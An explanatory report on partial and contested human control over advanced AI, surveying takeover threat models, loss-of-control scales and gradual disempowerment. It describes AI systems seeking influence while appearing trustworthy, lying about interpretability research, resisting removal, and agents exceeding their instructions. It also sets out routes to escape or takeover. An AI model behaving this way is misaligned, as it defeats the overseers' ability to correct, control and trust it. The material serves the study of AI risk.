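# Partial, shared and contested control over advanced AI

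## What it means to have some control over AI

Partial control over artificial intelligence (AI) is any state in which humans can direct or stop some advanced AI systems, or some of what those systems do, but not all. Most discussion of AI risk concerns two extremes, in which people either keep AI systems working for them or permanently lose the ability to do so. Many situations fall between these extremes. For example, a company may be unable to fix a fault that its supplier could fix in an afternoon, and a government may have full legal power over a system without knowing what the system is doing.

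An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one, usually with tools such as a web browser, a database or a phone line. An agent is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A takeover happens when AI systems, or people using them, gain power that no one else can take away.

Misalignment does not necessarily lead to takeover, or even to a loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people might still control a misaligned system if the safety measures around it are good enough, though researchers dispute whether any measures would be good enough for a highly capable one. Alignment also does not guarantee control for everyone, because a system that faithfully pursues its developer's aims may refuse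 a user's requests and so leave that user with less control.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Writers on loss of control rarely define control. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view and say that developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That suits their purpose of judging the quality of experiments on AI models, but it leaves out everyone who is not a developer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control for anyone who wants something, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

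Nobody controls the sunrise, since it comes whatever anyone does, and nobody controls a fair lottery by winning it. The holder of control, called an entity, can be a person, a company, a government, a loose community of researchers, or an AI agent whose behaviour is goal-directed enough. An entity's system is what it uses to reach its goals, such as staff, machines, rules and incentives.

This definition focuses on the people around the machine rather than the machine itself. A hospital could have no say in how a model works and still be in control, as long as its patients reliably get treated. The definition is also broad. Chin and colleagues accept that people who miss trains and governments that lose elections have lost control of something, and that such losses long predate AI. So broad a term would be nearly useless if they did not insist on saying who has control and at what level.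 In their running example, a delivery company leaves the steering of its trucks to its drivers but is still in control if the parcels arrive on time. If a driver steals the truck and the goods, control passes from the company to the driver.

They also express the idea as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which is "yes" when the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control, without qualification, if it only ever sets goals and builds systems that yield a "yes". Hardly anyone meets this definition if it is read strictly. It is more useful to fix *g* and check whether any available system *s* gives a "yes". An entity can then be in control of one goal and not of another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first, and partial control means getting a "yes" for some goals and a "no" for others.

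The notation gives the hospital's car park the same weight as its drug supply. Other researchers have drawn up scales of severity and persistence that partly address this problem. Chin and colleagues also let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal, so two observers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone has lost control.

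### The four requirements

An entity needs four things to be in control, according to Chin and colleagues, and it loses some control when any of them fails.

To have some control over AI, an entity must be able to set goals and change them. A patient in a coma can do neither. Much more often, the failure is limited to one area, as when a parliament deadlocks over one bill but governs normally in every other field. An entity may also be able to set goals but not change them. For example, an organisation that has paid heavily for an AI system built around one objective may find the system hard to redirect and too expensive to replace. The organisation then keeps achieving the goal it set years earlier, even if it now wants something else.

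Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that repeats as conditions change. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the target and turns the heating on if the room is too cold. When one step fails, the others may continue. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, and the unreliable readings ultimately led to the loss of the aircraft. People who are supposed to check an AI system's output can also fail at sensing, even when they have the power to intervene. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea ran a promotion with a slogan, allegedly written by a generative AI tool, that many Koreans took as mockery of their country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later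 without submitting it for approval.

Control also requires variety, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. His law of requisite variety (1956) holds that a system must have enough capacity to counteract any disturbance from its environment. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will in fact do (effective variety), and control depends on the latter. AI often adds variety, but it can also reduce it. They cite research in which continuous use of AI contributed to a fall in the rate at which endoscopists detected adenomas, a kind of growth in the bowel. The payments company Klarna shrank its workforce and credited its chatbots, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. An entity that lacks variety loses control only when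 conditions are difficult, so the loss is easy to miss.

Finally, the goals of the subsystems must align sufficiently with the goals of the whole, though they don't have to match completely. A driver who wants to learn the guitar at weekends is no threat to the delivery company. But Air Canada's chatbot was a problem in 2022, when it promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the airline's policy. Alignment here has a wider meaning than is usual in AI research, because it covers departments and employees as well as models.

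These last two requirements are in tension. Rules that keep a subsystem under control also limit how it can respond to unexpected events. For example, a driver who may never leave the set route cannot get round a closed road. An organisation that controls its AI agents more tightly may therefore become less able to reach its own goals, so partial control sometimes results from a reasonable compromise rather than neglect.

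### When one side's loss is nobody's gain

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. In December 2025 an AI coding agent deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon's cloud business, and a regional outage of more than 13 hours followed. Customers lost control of their services, but the agent gained none. The same can happen on a larger scale where many organisations rely on a few suppliers. Three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a single fault could cause many firms to lose control at once. In other cases one party does gain the control that another loses, as when a government uses AI to strengthen its hold over its citizens.

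In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales explains why the cases differ by distinguishing "power over" from "power to". Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, while "power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Illegitimate power over others always leaves someone worse off, but "power to" need not. For example, a researcher who grows rich by curing cancer also benefits patients.

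One quick argument for human disempowerment fails because it confuses "power to" with "power over". The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, which concerns "power to". But one party's gain implies another's loss only for "power over". The conclusion may still be true, since an AI system could use its "power to" to gain "power over" people, or could take resources that people need, but each of those steps needs its own defence.

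Bales then distinguishes three possible forms of human disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who pushes players hard, with their consent and for their good, does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and build lives worth living. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

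They can occur separately, which is why they matter for partial control. AI systems that grew wealthy and paid humans to work might hold considerable power over them without making their daily lives worse. Bales also imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. No one would have to be incapacitated, but humanity would have no say in nearly everything that happened. He grants that some people would not call this disempowerment.

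Bales argues that how far people would be disempowered depends largely on whether AI systems have broadly scoped goals, meaning goals that cover long periods and large scales. A system with modest goals has little reason to take away people's livelihoods or run civilisation. The route through "power over" people also requires capabilities in a middle range, strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough that human labour is still useful or human resistance still a threat. Bales leaves open whether that range exists and regards the existing arguments for the extreme cases as speculative. He focuses on AI systems that actively seize power and mostly sets aside the possibility that many systems with small goals might cumulatively disempower people, which is how several forms of partial control would arise.

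### A hospital network that runs on AI agents

Health care providers have begun to give routine work to AI agents. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). Suppose a hospital network has gone much further. Agents from a single supplier answer its phones, book appointments, allocate beds and reorder drugs. The model runs on the supplier's computers, and the network has laid off most of its schedulers.

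| | Set goals | See errors | Intervene | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | For its own patients only | At once, one patient at a time | Can override a single booking | No |
| Hospital network | Chooses targets from the supplier's options | In monthly figures | Can change targets, but not the model | By contract yes; in practice it lacks the staff to cope |
| Supplier | Trains the model and sets its defaults | In logs from every customer, without patients' outcomes | Can retrain the model or undo an update | Yes, within minutes |
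| State | Through laws and licences | Late, from inspections and complaints | Can fine the supplier or order changes | By legal order, at the price of closed clinics |

The supplier then issues an update. The network has told the agents to keep appointments filled, and after the update they begin to favour patients who reliably turn up. Frail patients, who miss more appointments, wait longer. A nurse notices that one man has had no follow-up and books him in by hand. The network's managers are pleased to see attendance rise. The supplier could undo the update within hours, but it finds no fault in its logs because the agents are doing well on the measure it records. The health inspectorate learns of the problem the following year.

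The network can still fill its clinics, but it has lost control over whether they treat the sickest patients first, which is their purpose. It failed first on alignment, because it used a poor proxy for its real goal, and its sensing then hid the mistake. The nurse senses the problem well but has almost no variety in how she can respond, since she can rescue one patient but can't change the rule. The supplier has the most control over the software but no goal that concerns these patients. The state can decide whether such agents may operate, but it has little control over what they do day to day.

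The last column of the table may overstate how much control the parties have. Three of the four have the formal power to switch the agents off, but the network has nobody to take over the bookings, and a minister who closed every clinic in a region would be unlikely to keep the job. A power that no one will use adds nothing to effective variety, even if the contract describes it clearly. No one in this example has taken power, either. Some patients have lost a little of their power to live well, a mild incapacitation in Bales's terms, but no human or machine dominates them.

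### Degrading, diffuse, shared and contested control

Partial control varies in how it comes about and in whether the parties accept it, and one institution can show several forms at once.

Control degrades when it weakens step by step, with no single decisive event. When this happens across whole societies, it is called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. In the invented network, control would degrade if a few schedulers were cut each year until nobody on the staff could run a clinic by hand.

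Control is diffuse when so many people and systems each hold part of it that no one can steer the overall result. The hospital's, insurers' and pharmacies' agents might all follow their instructions while the queue for surgery grows longer.

Shared control is a division of decisions or resources that the parties accept. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) describes a modest case at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic, where workers help shape AI investments and tool design.

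Control is contested when rivals each hold some means of control and try to gain more. Those means include a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that define the model), computing power, training, deployment permissions, law and force. The hospital network would be caught in such a contest if the state threatened the supplier's licence and the supplier responded by threatening to withdraw its agents from every ward in the country.

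## How existing threat models treat outcomes short of takeover

A threat model for AI describes, step by step, how a harm would come about and what must be true for each step to happen. Most of the well-known ones are meant to explain how humanity might lose everything, so they tend to treat partial control as a stage on the way to a final outcome. More recent policy papers place losses of control on a scale from an unwanted online purchase to human extinction.

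### One dominant power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the terms of much of this debate in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a world order a singleton if only one effective agency makes decisions at the highest level. That agency could be an AI system or a world government. The alternative is a multipolar scenario, which Arnold and Dakara define in *Multipolar Scenarios* as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world.

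To form a singleton by its own strength, an agent needs a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The lead required depends on the strength of the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

An agent can also have such a lead and not use it. In *Superintelligent takeover*, Walker draws on Bostrom to argue that human considerations kept the United States from using its nuclear monopoly to form a singleton in the 1940s, and that a dominant AI system might face few such barriers. However, a small stock of bombs may not have given the United States a decisive advantage.

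Half of the world's economic output is a cautious upper estimate of the lead a project needs to dominate, since a project that produced more than everyone else combined could do so without attacking anyone. If a project starts with 1% of world output and everyone else's output stays constant, it must grow 99-fold to match the rest. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or 20 months if its output doubles every three months. But if a similar rival follows one month behind and grows at the same rate, the leader is never more than about 26% larger than the rival, because 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. Through economic growth alone, a short lead therefore produces contested control rather than domination. However, persuasion, hacking or a new weapon could make a much smaller lead decisive, and a project could build its strength during a takeover, as Napoleon did with his Grande Armée.

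In his chapter on multipolar scenarios, Bostrom suggests that a divided world might not stay divided, because a second technological leap could give one of several superintelligent systems a decisive advantage, or the rivals might unite by treaty. *Paths to singleton*, another classification of possible outcomes, likewise holds that a multipolar world may or may not last, whereas a singleton is overwhelmingly likely to last once it exists.

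Whether power stays divided also affects humanity's chances of keeping some of it. Suppose each new advanced AI system has a 10% chance of being friendly, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If a single system takes over, the chance that it is friendly is 10%. If ten systems emerge independently, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, but on average nine of the ten will not be. How much one friendly system would help humanity depends on what the other nine could do to it. The 65% figure assumes that the systems are independent, which is doubtful if companies train them in similar ways.

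An AI system could do enormous harm without being able to dominate anyone. If it destroyed civilisation and itself, it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom defines one. Some researchers therefore use a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths.

### Losing control without a dominant power

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways of losing control that do not begin with anyone gaining a decisive advantage. He thinks the usual picture, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly dominates everyone, is probably wrong unless AI progress is very fast.

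His first story, "going out with a whimper", starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. An AI system can learn by trial and error to reduce reported crimes, but it can't learn to prevent crime this way because nobody can count the crimes that go unreported. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching easily measured goals, so society increasingly pursues proxies for what it wants. Companies end up profiting by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces create a false sense of security by hiding their failures. Investors still nominally own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world.

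For a while people notice these problems and fix them with better measures and new rules. As the system grows more complex, the fixes become too hard for human reasoning and require AI that is itself trained on some easily measured target, so the same problem affects the fixes. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and some could argue that the AI systems' purposes are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

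In Christiano's scenario, human control degrades and becomes diffuse. He is ambiguous about how much remains at the end. He says humans lose any real ability to influence society's course, but also that their values are still one force among many, though not a particularly strong one.

His second story, "going out with a bang", concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that score well, and these systems would have a reason to do so because good scores lead to deployment. They would at first be useful and look harmless. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy would not help, because seeming trustworthy would then be the best way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

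Eventually society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, and a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off a cascade of failures. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order to a largely automated army and find that it has no effect. Their attempts to respond run into the same problem. They still have legal authority over the army but no longer control it, much as the hospital network in the earlier example had a contractual right to switch off agents it could not do without.

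Christiano expects the two stories to interact, with influence-seeking systems turning the slow decline into a rapid collapse. Some readers have objected that he makes the slow decline sound gentler than it would be. If most effective armies are robotic by then, AI systems that pursue bad proxies will also control the weapons, and they could take people's property by force even if every earlier step was gradual. On this view, the slow decline also ends in a takeover, and partial control is only a stage before it.

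Other researchers have turned stories like these into a causal diagram. They separate catastrophes in which one AI project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage from a "loss of control", in which AI systems gain influence gradually and in many places. The second category includes Christiano's two stories. Both require misaligned AI and probably a society that depends on it, since people could otherwise switch the systems off and recover. The category also includes extreme competition, which requires neither misalignment nor dependence. In that case AI does what people ask, but companies and countries use it to compete so fiercely that they destroy most of what they value.

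Those researchers acknowledge that the diagram is too binary. It leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which some AI systems are aligned and others are not. It therefore doesn't cover much of what this report calls partial control.

### Endings in which humans keep a share

Forecasters who expect fast but continuous progress have described some mixed endings. In one, people hand most of the economy to millions of AI assistants whose goals differ slightly from human ones. By luck, the assistants also differ enough from one another that they find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy. They earn money, perhaps far more than humans do, and pursue their goals legally. Elections need special rules, because a system that could make 100 million copies of itself would win any close vote. Humans are poor and have little political influence, but they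 have the same legal protections as everyone else.

The stronger party has no obvious reason to keep to such an arrangement. The forecasters compare humans in this scenario to Native Americans, who lost their conflict with European settlers but still hold some land and rights. They still hold them partly because many of the settlers' descendants object on moral grounds to taking the rest. Native Americans could also do enough damage in a conflict to deter one, and other minorities support their rights for fear of being next. However, AI systems may have no moral objection, and humans could do less damage as the systems grew stronger. Humans would then depend on coalitions, which would protect them only if some AI systems cared about people or worried about their own position.

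The number and variety of AI factions would affect how much room humans have to bargain. If a system's values come mainly from the original training of its base model, all copies of one company's model might act together, and three to ten leading companies would produce three to ten blocs. These could settle matters by treaty and would not need laws that protect minorities. If each copy instead gets different values from further training for its own job, the factions may be smaller and more varied, which would leave humans more room to bargain. In either case, the forecasters expect this period to last only three or four years before AI systems are too far ahead for human factions to matter.

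In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace questions whether an AI system with unusual goals has to hide them until it can take over the world. She imagines a system that wants there to be red vertical stripes near the letter X, and could pursue this by designing a flag, promoting an emoji or inventing slang. A system that talks to billions of people every day could also treat its own values as normal and let them spread.

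Grace argues that taking over 1% of the world might bring something like 1% of the future in expectation, and that nothing special happens to the value of a share when it reaches 100%. Suppose that a system values the future in proportion to its share, and can either gain a share *s* safely through persuasion or attempt a takeover that succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It does better with persuasion whenever *s* > *p*. If *s* is 1%, a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of takeover should choose persuasion, while a system with a one-in-ten chance should not. The argument is strongest for systems that are cleverer than most people but still far from able to take over the world.

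One reply is that the holder of a small share will probably lose it in a later conflict. Grace accepts this risk but points out that if someone ends up with everything, the holder of 1% has some chance of being the winner. If she is right, people should expect less scheming and more open attempts to change human values, well before any system could take over the world.

She is not sure this would be bad, because people might go on happily talking to each other in symbols that also pleased an AI system. It would be worse if the system wanted people to spend all their time on its stripes. In Chin and colleagues' terms, such a system would affect how people set their goals. People might go on getting what they wanted without noticing that the system had changed their wants.

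### *AI 2027* and its successors

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research, and China steals the weights of its best model. OpenBrain's AI systems develop misaligned long-term goals. Its researchers discover that their AI has been lying about interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), apparently because that research could expose its misalignment. With China a few months behind, OpenBrain must decide whether to carry on.

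If the United States races ahead, the government deploys its AI systems throughout the military and in policymaking. The AI oversees a rapid build-up of robots and then kills all humans with a bioweapon. If the United States slows down, it merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can monitor. The resulting superintelligence is aligned with a small committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee happens to use its power largely for good. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it receives some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

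AI 2027 contains several kinds of partial control before its story branches. OpenBrain directs its models but can't tell whether they are honest, the government wants more power over OpenBrain, and China has a stolen copy. This phase ends within about a year. Even in the slowdown ending, no single party controls everything, since a misaligned AI system keeps a share by agreement. The team wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular ending, so the two endings illustrate possible outcomes but don't survey them all.

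Divided control has a larger role in the team's later scenarios. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, describes what the team thinks should happen instead. The United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under the plan. The plan aims for shared control, whereas in *AI 2027* divided control lasts only until someone wins.

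### How bad and how lasting

Takeover scenarios are of limited use to an official who has to decide whether last week's incident was serious. Early writers treated loss of control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not. Taken literally, this means that a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules has already crossed it. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, called the concept "poorly defined to date".

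In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose three degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of the term. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of these end in human extinction. The others involve pandemics, failing infrastructure, war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

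One existing threat model rates each scenario by severity and persistence. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly they suffer. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt, both by stopping the AI system and by halting any process it has set off. The model compares interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, without standing the fallen ones back up.

Deviation, the mildest degree, covers harm that is limited and easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.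 Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, with extinction as one example.

Stix and colleagues take the line between Deviation and Bounded loss from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjust this threshold for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They then convert a loss of *x* dollars into a score with the formula 100 × log₁₀(*x*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so that a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The threshold scores 62, and the smallest loss among the 12 scenarios, $30 billion, scores 71, so no scenario counts as Deviation. Eight count as Bounded and four as Strict.

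Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not mean today's incidents when they talk about loss of control. The inference is rather weak, because people who write scenarios have little reason to invent small ones. Stix and colleagues also dropped 28 of the 40 scenarios for lack of detail and left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain. Slow and diffuse losses were therefore unlikely to appear on the graph.

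The graph also cannot distinguish severity from persistence. The scenarios rarely give enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues use the same damage estimate for both axes, and every point lies on the diagonal. A one-week blackout that costs $50 billion is severe but brief. A small country's permanent loss of some influence over the AI systems in its schools is mild but lasting, as are many forms of partial control. The graph cannot place these two examples in opposite corners, where they belong. Stix and colleagues accept that economic damage may not be the perfect proxy and suggest that others could try measures of health or wellbeing.

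*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats losing control over an AI system as a psychological harm in itself, which people should prevent even if no other harm follows.

The *Playbook*'s most useful idea for studying partial control may be the "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a Bounded or Strict loss once triggered. People could create this state by giving capable systems more and more access to keep up with competitors, or a system could obtain the access on its own. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an ordinary fault in a system whose goals are fine.

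In the meantime people still direct the systems, and the loss of control is only "suspended". Stix and colleagues think that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control, since each change in a system's abilities, permissions or use is another chance for it to happen. But their argument mainly shows that nobody can rule out a serious malfunction in advance, not that one is likely in any given decade.

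### Warning levels and official definitions

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) wrote *AI Loss of Control Risk* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, and they grade the evidence rather than the damage. They look for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

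At level 0, nobody has observed any of the indicators. At level 1, they appear only in research. At level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, or several studies point to the same indicator. At level 3, there are consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators occur in the same system. At level 4, incidents are widespread, three or more indicators occur in a single case, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have failed, corrections do not work, and people are suffering large-scale harm.

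This scale can register a loss of control before it costs anyone money, so it suits the gradual loss of control that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect. They warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale. They take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven indicators have appeared in both production and research, which rules out levels 0 and 1 by their criteria.

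*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It offers no scale for degrees of loss of control. Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they recommend that governments agree on a shared definition and criteria for detection.

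The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues complained that it was unclear whether this included losses that people could reverse at great cost. The new wording includes such losses, so it covers at least the upper part of the Bounded range. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase.

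According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a loss-of-control scenario requires AI systems that can undermine human control, that tend to do so, and that people have deployed where they have the opportunity. The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight, and mostly sets aside passive loss, in which people rely so heavily on AI that they stop exercising control. Christiano's "whimper" scenario has elements of both, since people rely on systems that also manipulate them.

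### When another person gains the control

All of these scales and definitions focus on what an AI system does to people in general. Suppose instead that a government orders a company to hand over its most capable model and then runs it competently. The model does exactly what its new operators ask. Nearly all of the company's control over the model has passed to the government.

| Account | Must an AI system misbehave? | Is the seizure a loss of control? |
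|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, through misalignment or malfunction | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Yes, by leaving its authorised limits | No, if the government now counts as the operator |
| Somani and colleagues | Yes, by escaping adequate oversight | No, if the government oversees it adequately |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes, by operating outside anyone's control | No, since someone controls it |
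| EU Code of Practice | Not explicitly | Perhaps, since some humans can no longer direct it |

The last row refers to the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, which defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition does not specify which humans, so a literal reading could include the company's staff, though the code's drafters were probably thinking of models that nobody can direct.

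Economic damage is a particularly poor measure of a transfer of control. If control of a model passes from a company to the government, the company may lose billions of dollars, but total output need not fall if the government puts the model to equally good use. In a more extreme example, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few people gain power over everyone's future, and rapid growth and prosperity follow. A dollar estimate would show a gain even though everyone else has lost their say.

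Several of these documents mention people who want AI systems to escape control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers malicious users, people who think less human control would be good, and people who want to free systems they have become attached to. The *Singapore Consensus* covers the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems. In these cases a person causes the loss of control but does not gain that control.

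Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closer in a thought experiment about the Soviet Union, where two kinds of loss of control happened in parallel. Citizens lost control *to* a political system as they gradually gave up property and free speech to the party. People also lost control *of* the system, which nobody fully directed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI, but their AI version leaves out the human winners found in the Soviet example. Their warning levels don't account for such winners either, so a company that used perfectly obedient AI systems to dominate a country would remain at level 0.

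The term "loss of control" has an older, broader use. Stix and colleagues looked at other industries and found that in defence it can mean that an adversary has gained control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, even if the weapon is working perfectly.

There are good reasons to define the term more narrowly for AI. An emergency team needs to know whether anyone can stop a system, and it would learn little from a category that included every corporate takeover and stolen laptop. Stix and colleagues also worry that a loose definition would lead people to raise false alarms. But a narrow definition can mean that no one watches for some events. Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control within its mandate, while its American counterpart focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither description clearly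 covers people seizing control of a system from others.

Chin and colleagues insist on saying who has control, and at what level, which suggests a way to record such cases. An assessor could give each party its own row in a table and list the goals it can reliably achieve before and after the event. In the example, the company can no longer decide who uses its model, while the government can. A third row for the public might show no change at first and a large loss later, if the government used the model for surveillance. The assessor could still rate each loss by its severity and persistence. However, a table of gains and losses gives no single number that could trigger an emergency response, and Somani and colleagues found that such a trigger was missing.

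## Gradual loss of human influence over economies, states and culture

People could lose their influence over society even if every AI system did what its owner asked and nobody set out to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill those roles at lower cost, institutions may keep running smoothly while giving people less and less of what they want.

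### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues regard economies, states and cultures as fairly well aligned with human interests, in that they broadly give people what they want. People secure some of this alignment explicitly, through votes, strikes and boycotts. The rest is implicit and arises because these systems depend on human labour and thought.

Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, and the customer can afford it because someone pays for the customer's labour too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output in the United States. As long as people do most of the work and most of the buying, the economy will mostly produce what people want, without anyone planning it.

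States depend on people in a similar way. Even a dictator needs officials to collect taxes and police to keep order, and both can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped bring about public schooling and wider political rights. Their examples are South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations.

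Culture has a weaker safeguard. An ideology can't survive without believers, so one that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. But it can do terrible harm first, and this safeguard has failed to prevent many persecutions and genocides.

Kulveit and colleagues note that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no one has lived without it. It is hard to test for the same reason. The closest examples of its absence are rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens, though even they need people to run the ministries and staff the army.

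### How AI could make people unnecessary

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people, but AI may eventually do both. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, while a person still has to know which sum to do.

Employers would have several reasons to replace human workers with AI. A company that has a person check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, and have few equivalent obligations for AI. Once people expect AI to do a job, they stop training for it, and the shortage of skilled people then gives employers more reason to use AI.

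Rising wages might give workers little warning of a later collapse in pay. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

As people become less necessary, their means of influence weaken. A strike has little effect if the employer can replace the strikers overnight. Consumers' choices matter less if they account for a smaller share of spending. Votes still decide who governs, but politicians may rely on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. A government with automated police and soldiers no longer has to worry that they will refuse an order, and AI surveillance could let it stop protests before they start.

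AI systems could also spread ideas without humans believing them. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney persists partly because machines reproduce it easily. It did little harm, but an ideology that spread this way could survive even if it was bad for people.

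### From relative to absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and languages benefit from modern tools but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even though the economy as a whole is rich. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation.

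A hypothetical country illustrates how one could lead to the other. It has ten million adults and taxes all income at 25%. Over 20 years its economy grows fourfold, prices stay the same, and AI companies come to earn most of the income. The state spends 150 billion of its new revenue on public services and pays out the rest in equal grants to all adults.

| | At first | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
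| Wages | 280 billion | 80 billion |
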